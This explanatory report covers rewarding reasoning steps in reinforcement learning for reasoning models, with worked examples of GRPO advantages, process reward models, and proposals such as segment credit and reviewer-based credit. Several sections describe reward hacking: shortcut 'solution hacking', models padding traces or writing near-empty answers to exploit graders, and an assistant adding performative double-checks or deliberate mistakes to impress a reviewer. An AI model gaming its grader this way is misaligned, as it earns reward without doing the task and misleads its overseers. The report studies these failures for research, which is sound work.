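# Grading the Chain of Thought: Rewarding Reasoning Steps as Well as Answers, and the Risks of a Faulty Grader

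## How reasoning models are trained, and what a grade on reasoning adds

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. One complete chain of thought for one problem is a trace. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In most of this training, the score depends only on the final answer. Researchers have long proposed scoring the reasoning too, as a whole or piece by piece. The model could then learn more from each attempt, but reasoning is harder to grade than a final answer, and a grader that misjudges it can teach the model to reason worse.

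### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats this as a series of decisions. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text. The policy is the model's rule for choosing tokens, though researchers also use the word for the model being trained. A rollout is one attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy. Sampling is partly random, so rollouts on the same problem differ, and training works by comparing them.

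*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such training run, for DeepSeek's model R1-Zero. Each training step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming contest problems, it ran the submitted code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between the required tags, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the score. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

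An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Researchers call it a verifiable reward when a check of this sort computes it. Training on verifiable rewards remains common, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, and the usual algorithm is still GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook on training language models, Lambert simplifies the update in this family of algorithms to a product of two quantities. The first is the direction to move the parameters to make a given token more likely. The second is a number for how good the choice of that token was. The update makes the token more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number is usually the advantage, which is how much better the choice did than expected.

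That raises the problem of what to expect. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second large model to predict it. GRPO drops the second model and uses the average score of the group of rollouts on the same problem. If a group has *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of any token.

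*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) works out the advantages when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Before the division, if *k* of *R* rollouts are right, each right one gets 1 − *k*/*R* and each wrong one gets −*k*/*R*. If one rollout in 16 is right, it gets +15/16 and each wrong one gets −1/16. If all the rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training draws mostly on problems the model solves some of the time.

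### One problem, three traces

Suppose the problem is to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms. The answer is 1/4. The policy produces three rollouts, each with three steps.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and answer | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16 divides both numbers | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 | 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so 1/4 | 1 | +0.71 |
| Slip | 16 divides both numbers | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 | 64 ÷ 16 = 3, so 1/3 | 0 | −1.41 |
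| Lucky | Both numbers contain a 6 | Cross out both 6s | What is left is 1/4 | 1 | +0.71 |

The average reward is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, which gives the advantages in the last column. The lucky trace gets the same reward as the sound one, although crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. The same trick would turn 16/62 into 1/2, when the correct result is 8/31.

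The slip trace has a different problem. Its first two steps are correct and identical to those in the sound trace, yet they receive the full penalty for the mistake in step 3. These shared steps get +0.71 from the sound trace and −1.41 from the slip trace, for a total of about −0.7. So this group of rollouts, taken alone, makes correct division less likely and crossing out digits more likely.

Mishra and colleagues prove the general result that when the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes the case of the slip trace, in which tokens before the error receive the same penalty as tokens after it. Deciding which parts of a trace deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of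 LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), uniform credit directs part of the update to uninformative tokens and weakens the signal at the tokens that mattered.

One of these two faults is less serious because more data corrects it. As Mishra and colleagues note, the reward of a single rollout is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how good a token was. Dividing by a common factor leads to the right answer more often than not, so that step should receive positive credit over many rollouts, though this takes a lot of sampling. But if a lucky shortcut reliably reaches the right answer on the training problems, the outcome reward reinforces it however many rollouts the developer samples.

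To measure how often lucky traces occur, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model check rollouts with correct answers from three models for invalid steps. It found them in 20–40% of the rollouts. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose, but the flawed share stayed at about 30% throughout. Ding and colleagues argue that such rollouts are still useful early in training, because they help a model improve quickly before it can produce fully sound solutions.

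Other measurements are more favourable to outcome rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), the average share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily during training, on easy and hard questions alike, though a substantial fraction of responses still contained flaws. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) suggests how both findings could be true. On a group of hard examples that models failed to learn, the reasoning behind correct answers started out poor and improved little, so the average can rise while these examples lag behind. All three works rely on automated judges of reasoning, which make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Outcome rewards often seem to improve reasoning as a side effect while leaving a sizeable amount of bad reasoning in place.

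### Adding a score for the reasoning

A process reward depends on the reasoning itself. Whatever assigns it is a process grader: a person, a language model with a grading prompt, or a process reward model (PRM), which is a model trained to score reasoning steps. Developers seldom let a process reward replace the check on the answer, and the more usual design adds the two together. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise in a form equivalent to this:

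$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Correct}(q,s) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(q, s_{1:k}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)}\right]$$

Here *q* is the problem, *s* is a trace of *K* steps, and 𝔼 is the average over problems and rollouts. Correct(*q*, *s*) is the outcome reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term adds up the grader's scores, where *r*(*q*, *s*₁:ₖ) is the score for step *k* given everything up to that point. The weight α sets how much those scores count relative to a right answer.

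The last term penalizes drift from a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares the probabilities that the current policy π and π_ref give to the same trace. Averaged over rollouts, this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

The value of α determines how many good steps count as much as a right answer. Suppose a perfect grader scores the three traces, giving 1 to a step that is valid and rests on valid steps, and 0 to any other. The sound trace scores 1, 1, 1 and the slip trace scores 1, 1, 0. The lucky trace scores 1, 0, 0, because both numbers do contain a 6 but every later step is invalid. With α at 0.5 and the drift penalty left out, the totals are 2.5 for the sound trace, 1.5 for the lucky one and 1 for the slip. The group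 average is now 1.67, so the lucky trace has moved from above average to slightly below it, and training would mildly discourage it. It still outranks the slip trace. The two tie when α reaches 1, and with a larger α the slip trace scores higher despite its wrong answer.

Adding the scores into one total corrects the ranking of the traces but still gives every token in a trace the same credit. Step scores can also give different tokens different credit. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-level version of GRPO that uses the step scores without a separate answer reward. It normalises all the step scores in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the trace. With the same perfect grader, the results for the three traces are as follows.

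| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.12 | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| Slip | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| Lucky | −2.12 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

Crossing out the 6s now gets the heaviest penalty. The two correct steps shared by the sound and slip traces get a net upward push of about +2.1 and +0.7, whereas the outcome reward alone pushed them down. The separation is still imperfect, because step 2 of the slip trace is correct and was graded as correct, but the step after it makes its advantage negative.

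All of this assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. A grader that accepted the crossing-out would give the lucky trace 1, 1, 1, which would again put it level with the sound trace, and it would also have explicitly approved the bad step. Simply summing the step scores also rewards length, because every extra step that scores above zero raises the total. This makes reward hacking possible (earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure).

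The drift penalty is the standard defence against pushing a policy too far towards an imperfect reward, as *ARMOR* (2026) notes, but its strength varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself rather than to its starting point. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has no drift penalty. That seems reasonable when a program checks answers against a known solution, because the policy has less to exploit, but it is harder to justify when part of the reward comes from a learned grader.

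### Choosing answers, guiding search and training

Claims that process graders "work" can refer to different uses. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates uses after training, when a finished model is answering questions, from the use of a grader's scores as rewards.

The simplest way to use a grader after training is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines formally, the model writes *N* complete traces, the grader scores each one, and the system returns the trace with the highest score. Given the three traces above, a good grader would score the sound one highest. A grader can also guide a search while the model is still writing. In beam search, the model generates several continuations, the grader scores the partial traces, and the system drops the weak ones. The system would probably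 drop the lucky trace at step 2.

Neither of these changes the model. It will still cross out 6s just as often, and a grading mistake spoils only one answer. When the scores serve as rewards in training, a mistake changes the parameters, and the policy shifts towards whatever the grader tends to overrate. The shift also makes the grader's task harder. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from a finite set of examples, while a policy in training produces text increasingly unlike them, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A grader's good record in choosing among finished answers is therefore weak evidence that it will be a good source of reward. The rest of this report concerns graders that supply reward in training.

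### Private reasoning and submitted solutions

A reasoning model usually writes a chain of thought and then a response to the user. The response may itself be reasoning, such as a proof. Grading that proof is a different intervention from grading the chain of thought, even though both reward "reasoning" in the everyday sense.

DeepSeek's later work on theorem proving is an example of the former. A proof has no final number to check, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs. They therefore trained a second model to score the prover's finished proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The proof is the product, so its quality is what the developer wants to reward. GRPO still applies the resulting advantage to every token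 of the rollout, including the private working, but a false start in the working is not penalized as long as the finished proof is good.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought under ordinary reasoning training to a person's private thinking, which nobody punishes. A reward on the chain of thought removes that freedom. A step-by-step grader penalizes the reasoning itself, so it has to score an abandoned idea or a rough guess as either an error or a useful part of the search.

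Developers sometimes apply some rewards to a model's chain of thought and others only to its final output. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, the reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward model for harmlessness scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. R1 was also rewarded for the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language, regardless of whether the reasoning was correct.

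## The proposals to reward whole traces, segments and steps

Proposals for rewarding reasoning differ in what they score, what they count as good, and how they use the score to train the model. They can score a whole trace, a segment, a step or a single token. Scoring smaller units shows more precisely which parts of the reasoning deserve credit, but the developer has to decide where each unit ends, and the grader has more judgements to get right.

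The proposals also differ in the quality they reward. A grader may look for steps that are correct, that bring the solution closer, that contributed to the answer, or that are relevant to the question. A step often has one of these qualities without another. Restating the problem is correct but makes no progress, and crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer but is invalid. *VersaPRM* (2025), which presents a process reward model for several subjects, requires a "good" step to be correct, fit the steps before it and take a reasonable direction, though that direction may later fail. A correct but redundant step is only "OK". A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad even if it is right, so training on these labels could discourage difficult steps as well as wrong ones.

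The remaining choice is whether the grader adds reward, as in the formula for *J* above, or only divides the reward from the answer check. In the second case, the answer check sets the total, and the grader determines which parts of the trace receive it.

### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one incorrect step.

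In outcome training, the model attempted each problem many times and learned to imitate the attempts that reached the right answer. In process training, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. When the most common answer from 96 attempts was used, final-answer error was similar, at 23.5% for outcome training and 22.3% for process training. Trace error was 19.8% for outcome training and 11.4% for process training. In one solution, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks.

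The trace error rates are noisy. Raters checked 200 problems per model, and the 19.8% figure ranges from 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake to 31.7% if one was enough. The process-trained model in this comparison also learned by imitating people and received no rewards for individual steps.

Uesato and colleagues tested step rewards separately. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, and the researchers trained a process reward model on these labels. For each step, the policy wrote 96 candidates and the reward model picked the best one. The researchers then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. A second run used a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right, which picked the best of 96 complete solutions. Both runs started from the model trained on human solutions, and both used their reward model again at test time to select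 an answer. The run with step labels had 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% trace error, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the second run, so the step labels brought no measurable benefit.

The likely reason is that the outcome-trained grader had learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

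Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) reported a clearer advantage for step labels. The researchers used MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, then compared them by best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the best of N solutions to a problem. The step-trained model's choice was right on 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, and its lead over the other model widened as N grew.

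The scores were not used to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the result, describes it as training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". That description overstates the result, since the experiment showed only that step labels can produce a better judge of finished solutions.

### The case for grading reasoning

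Another argument for grading reasoning, besides more precise credit, is safety. OpenAI argued that rewarding steps trains a model directly to reason in ways that people endorse, while an outcome reward may reinforce a process that nobody would approve of.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, which might learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its merits, a later rise in reported satisfaction would not increase the assistant's reward. But graders would then have to understand the work. A developer can score a computer chip's layout by its area and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

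In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for "solution hacking" in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A model hacks a solution when it reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of carrying out the derivation that the problem was meant to test. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. One model took the sixth root of that number to estimate the size of the primes, then tried nearby primes until a product matched.

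A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among correct answers to the two harder groups, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and much weaker model.

On 300 solutions that specialists had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their hack rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. That reasoning depends on hacks being common, since at the same error rates false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. The panel flagged so few textbook solutions that its false-alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, but the exact rates elsewhere are uncertain.

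Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome-only training causes these shortcuts. They reason that when only the final answer counts, guessing and checking always beats giving up. They did not train models to test this, and their comparison of successive model versions does not settle it. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three Gemini versions. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions and then rose to 35.2% in the next.

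Even if the conjecture is right, checking each step for errors might not help much, because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be carried out without any errors. Ren and colleagues ran a conventional step checker on solutions with correct answers. It found no error in 14.7% of the hacks, and it flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions for small mistakes. To discourage shortcuts, a grader would have to judge whether the method was legitimate, which is harder than finding an arithmetic mistake.

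Whether a developer should discourage all shortcuts is also debatable. Someone who just needs the six primes is well served by the search. When Ren and colleagues instructed three models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they could not derive an answer, the strictest instruction cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models abstained on 22.5% of problems, and the share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Training with a reward might turn out differently from giving an instruction, but the result shows that discouraging shortcuts does not automatically lead models to derive more answers properly.

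### Scoring a whole trace on several qualities

One proposal avoids dividing the trace into steps at all. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, give each whole trace three scores:

- Confidence is based on the probabilities that the policy assigned to its own words.
- Relevance measures how well the reasoning fits the question and any supporting documents, and whether it leads to the stated answer.
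- Coherence is the score that an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model gives to the reasoning as a piece of text.

They combine these with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, turn the result into an advantage, and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage from the answer check. The reasoning score can distinguish between traces even when their answers are all right or all wrong. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of traces that both reached the right answer. The model scored 46.6% on a set of MATH problems when trained to prefer the higher-scoring trace, and 42.0% when the preferred trace was chosen at random.

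In Wang and colleagues' main results, which cover three models and eight benchmarks, GRPO training with the combined reward beat training with the answer reward alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, the baseline was weak. For Qwen3-8B, training on answers alone left the score on the 2024 AIME unchanged at 38.0% and lowered the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 48.0% to 43.9%. With the combined reward, the scores rose to 45.3% on AIME and 56.6% on GPQA. An improvement over an unsuccessful training run is less informative than an improvement over a successful one.

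The three qualities also contributed unequally. When the researchers used the scores to choose among finished Llama traces, they got a right answer 78.55% of the time with coherence alone and 78.57% with all three. Confidence alone did slightly worse than random choice. So most of the useful signal, at least for selection, came from the existing reward model. None of the three scores measures whether the reasoning matches a known solution, so a fluent, confident and consistent mistake could score well.

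### Dividing the answer's reward among segments

Adding a reasoning score risks reward hacking, so *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on a process reward model as the main reward. One possible response is to replace the learned grader with a program. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation has declared input and output types, and a program checks whether a step respects them. This check needs no step labels, but it applies only to reasoning made up of operations with formal rules, which excludes reasoning in ordinary prose.

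Another response is to leave the reward for the answer alone and work out which parts of the trace earned it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, do this without any grader model. Let *V*(*s*) be the chance that the current policy will reach the right answer from point *s* in a trace. The advantage of segment *k*, which runs from point *s*ₖ to point *s*ₖ₊₁, is the change in that chance:

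$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

To estimate *V*, the method samples several continuations from each boundary and counts how many succeed. Suppose 3 of 9 continuations succeed from the start of a problem, 6 of 9 after the first segment, and 6 of 9 after the second. If the third segment then completes a correct answer, the three segments get advantages of +1/3, 0 and +1/3. A segment that lowers the chance of success gets a negative advantage even when the final answer is correct.

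These advantages always add up to the final reward minus the starting chance of success, which here is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The method therefore divides a fixed amount, without using a grader's judgement to decide the shares. But it rewards steps that make the correct answer more likely, even if they are invalid. In the 16/64 problem, nearly every continuation gives 1/4 once the model has crossed out the 6s, so that invalid step earns a large positive advantage.

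For short traces, Guo and colleagues place the boundaries so that each segment contains the same number of low-probability tokens, where the reasoning could have gone another way. They also apply the advantage only to those tokens. On GSM8K, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with this method and 45.7% with GRPO. Part of the gain came from updating only the low-probability tokens, since the same change raised GRPO to 53.6%. With that change in both methods, segment credit added about three points.

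Sampling from every boundary takes too much compute for long traces, so a second version arranges the samples as a tree and reuses them for training. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way with a limit of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. On MATH problems, it scored 73.6% with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. The method seems to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer words more than to solve new problems.

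In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra sampling. After each segment, they measure the probability the model assigns to the known right answer and to a reference solution. A segment that raises these probabilities receives a larger share of the trace's reward. If the shares add up to 1, the total reward stays the same, and in theory the best possible policy does too. In their main experiment, they instead scaled the shares so that the absolute values added up to 1, which preserves the total only if no share is negative.

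The results were mostly positive. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 85.0% with GRPO, but 58.3% against 60.0% on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so these differences amount to about a question or two. Gains on three other tests were two to three points. The training runs used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as runs without the redistribution. The method also normally needs a reference solution, and Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates can become meaningless when a problem has several very different solutions. A valid but unusual approach could lose credit because it lowers the probability of the reference solution.

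### A reviewer that divides the reward

Florian Dietz, an AI safety researcher, proposes having another language model divide the reward. In his *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, an assistant model solves a problem, and an automatic check decides whether the answer earns a reward. A reviewer model then reads the assistant's chain of thought, splits it into parts of whatever size it judges sensible, and explains which parts helped to solve the problem. Only tokens in the helpful parts receive reward. Dietz also suggests a variant in which the reviewer edits the trace, for instance by replacing an irrelevant detour with a short remark on why to skip it, and the assistant trains on the edited version.

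A reviewer would be more flexible than the segment methods above, which credit anything that makes the right answer more likely, including a lucky trick. A capable reviewer could recognise the trick and refuse it credit, and a developer could change what counts as helpful by rewriting the reviewer's instructions. Dietz accepts that reviewing every trace would be expensive.

He also warns that a mistaken reviewer could produce training signals that "hurt the model's performance instead of improving it". He proposes using several reviewers from different developers and training only on the parts of a trace where they agree. This would remove many individual mistakes but leave those the reviewers share. In the study by Ren and colleagues, judges from Google and Anthropic agreed on 92.5% of a sample of 300 solutions. The panel that combined them with an OpenAI judge still missed 39% of the hacks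 that specialists identified.

A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal also warned that the assistant might become performative, adding needless double-checks or making deliberate mistakes so that it can catch them. Dietz replied that this behavior cannot change the total reward, because the answer check has already fixed it. In the updated proposal, he describes gaming the reviewer as "a zero-sum game against itself".

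The total reward is fixed only if the shares are normalised, and the proposal does not include a method for doing so. If every token in a helpful step received the same reward, longer traces would receive more in total, as they do when step scores are summed. Dividing one fixed amount among the helpful parts prevents this.

But even with a fixed total, credit on the wrong step misdirects learning, because training adjusts each step's probability according to how its credit compares with that of other steps the model could have taken at the same point. Suppose two correct traces for 16/64 each have a total reward of 1. The plain trace does the work directly, while the showy one also says it will double-check but doesn't.

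| Step | Plain trace | Credit | Showy trace | Credit from an accurate reviewer | Credit from a mistaken reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 divides both numbers | 1/3 | 16 divides both numbers | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 | 1/3 | "Wait, let me double-check that" | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so 1/4 | 1/3 | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1 | 1 |

After step 1, the policy either does the division or writes the empty check. If these are the only options and *p* is the current probability of the check, the average push towards the check is proportional to

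$$p(1-p)\,(c_{\text{check}} - c_{\text{division}})$$

where each *c* is the average credit for taking that option. With *p* at 1/2, the accurate reviewer's credit gives −1/12, and the empty check becomes less common. The mistaken reviewer's credit gives +1/24, so the check becomes more common, although neither trace ever earned more than 1 in total. The mistaken reviewer also gives no credit to the step that found the common factor.

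This can reduce accuracy. Suppose the empty check distracts the model, so that showy traces succeed 65% of the time and plain ones 90%, and a wrong answer gets no reward. The average credit at step 2 is 0.65 × 1/2 = 0.325 for the check and 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.30 for the division. Training still favours the check, and would do so as long as showy traces succeeded more than 60% of the time. If the reward were split equally among the steps, the check would receive only about 0.22 and training would discourage it. Penalising wrong answers would also discourage the check, but the reviewer would then have to decide which steps to blame, and could get that wrong too.

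Fixing the total prevents one form of gaming, because the assistant cannot earn reward for a wrong answer by impressing the reviewer, as it can when the grader adds reward. But Dietz overlooks that the assistant can learn a bad habit without a higher total if the reviewer gives that habit more credit than the useful step it replaces.

Dietz described the proposal as "at the theoretical stage with planned experiments". The experiments were to start with mathematical word problems. Ielanskyi and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 that try related methods, using judge models to analyse traces step by step and assign credit.

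## What theory says about errors in step rewards

A grader that scores reasoning gives the policy something to optimise besides the right answer. The true reward measures what the developer wants, such as sound solutions, and the proxy reward is the score used in training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so reward hacking requires no intent to deceive.

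Skalse and colleagues (2022) worked out when a proxy reward is immune to hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their result as saying that a non-trivial proxy is immune only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. A learned grader of reasoning is very unlikely to do so, which is why it matters which of its errors do the most damage.

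### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a policy reducing 16/64 can either divide the numerator and denominator by 16 or cross out the 6s, and the grader gives 1 to a step it accepts and 0 to a step it rejects. As in the example of the mistaken reviewer, training favours whichever option has the higher average score.

If the grader reverses its verdict at random with probability *e*, the valid step scores 1 − *e* on average and the invalid step scores *e*. The difference is 1 − 2*e*, which is positive as long as the grader is right more than half the time. Random errors therefore weaken the signal without changing its direction. Suppose instead that the grader rejects 5% of valid steps at random but accepts crossing out every time.

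| Grader | Average score for dividing | Average score for crossing out | Difference | Accuracy if 2% of steps are crossing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | +1 | 100% |
| 20% random errors | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 | 80% |
| 40% random errors | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 60% |
| Always accepts crossing out | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 | 93% |

The grader in the last row is far more accurate than the one above it, but training with it leads the policy to cross out digits. Its accuracy also falls as training proceeds, and is below 50% once half the steps are crossing out digits.

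More data helps only against random errors. With 20% random errors, about 8 scores for each option make the difference three times as large as its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With 40% random errors, this takes about 108 scores for each option. More data from the last grader only makes the wrong conclusion more certain. A reward for the right answer can outweigh that grader's bias, but only if crossing out lowers accuracy enough. If the step score counts as much as a right answer, crossing out earns more reward unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

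A learned grader's errors are seldom strictly random, because it usually gives the same text the same score. The errors behave like noise if they are scattered across texts without a pattern, but if they cluster around a phrase, a style or a length, the policy can learn to produce text with that feature. Pan and colleagues note that small rewordings can change a reward model's score substantially, which gives a policy many easy variations to choose from.

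Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reach a similar conclusion about whole responses. Let the proxy score be the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, with both averaging zero. If *X* and *Z* follow normal distributions, the average true reward of responses with proxy score *x̂* is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

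where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward. Selecting on the noise wastes half the effort, but the true reward keeps rising. It can fall if the noise has a different distribution, or if the grader's errors depend on what the policy writes.

### Turning step scores into one number

The rule for combining step scores can create an incentive of its own. Consider three traces for the same problem:

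- Trace A reaches the right answer in five steps, each scored 0.95.
- Trace B reaches a wrong answer after twenty padding steps, each scored 0.5.
- Trace C is a single empty sentence scored 0.99, with no answer.

Only trace A earns the bonus of 1 for a right answer. The capped rule in the last row replaces each score with min(score − 0.9, 0) and adds up the results.

| Rule | A with bonus | A without bonus | B | C |
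|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.75 | 4.75 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Capped sum | 1 | 0 | −8 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives the padded wrong trace a higher score than the correct one. A bonus above 5.25 would reverse the order, but the policy could add more padding until the wrong trace scored higher again. The 2026 study *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes the same problem in other reinforcement learning tasks, where repeated step bonuses can favour longer attempts.

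The mean and the minimum rank A above B, but without the answer bonus they rank C, the empty sentence, first. C's high scores need not be errors, because an empty sentence can be a correct statement, and a grader of correctness would be right to score it highly. Training runs have produced both padding and near-empty answers, as a later section describes.

The mean also lets a policy hide a mistake by adding easy steps. One step scored 0.1 among four scored 0.95 gives a mean of 0.78, and fifteen more easy steps at 0.95 raise it to 0.91. The minimum stays at 0.1, but it is very sensitive to false alarms. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps at random, it rejects at least one step in 23% of sound five-step traces and 64% of sound twenty-step traces, so using the minimum systematically penalizes long traces.

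The capped sum removes the reward for padding, since no step can earn more than zero. A and C tie unless the bonus is added, which puts A ahead. Even with the bonus, a long correct solution can still score below an empty sentence. If the grader slightly underrates twenty sound steps, giving each 0.84, the solution loses 1.2 in total and ends at −0.2, while the empty sentence gets 0.

### Step rewards that cancel out

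In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged even when the scores behind it are wrong. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For a reasoning trace, the potential could be a grader's score for everything written so far. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ earns

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

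where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. With γ at 1, the rewards for a trace of *K* steps add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_{K-1})] = \Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of every finished trace is zero, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀). This depends only on the problem, so it shifts the total reward of every trace for that problem by the same amount. The same holds for discounted totals when the discount is below 1.

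In the following example, the grader overrates the lucky trace that crosses out the 6s.

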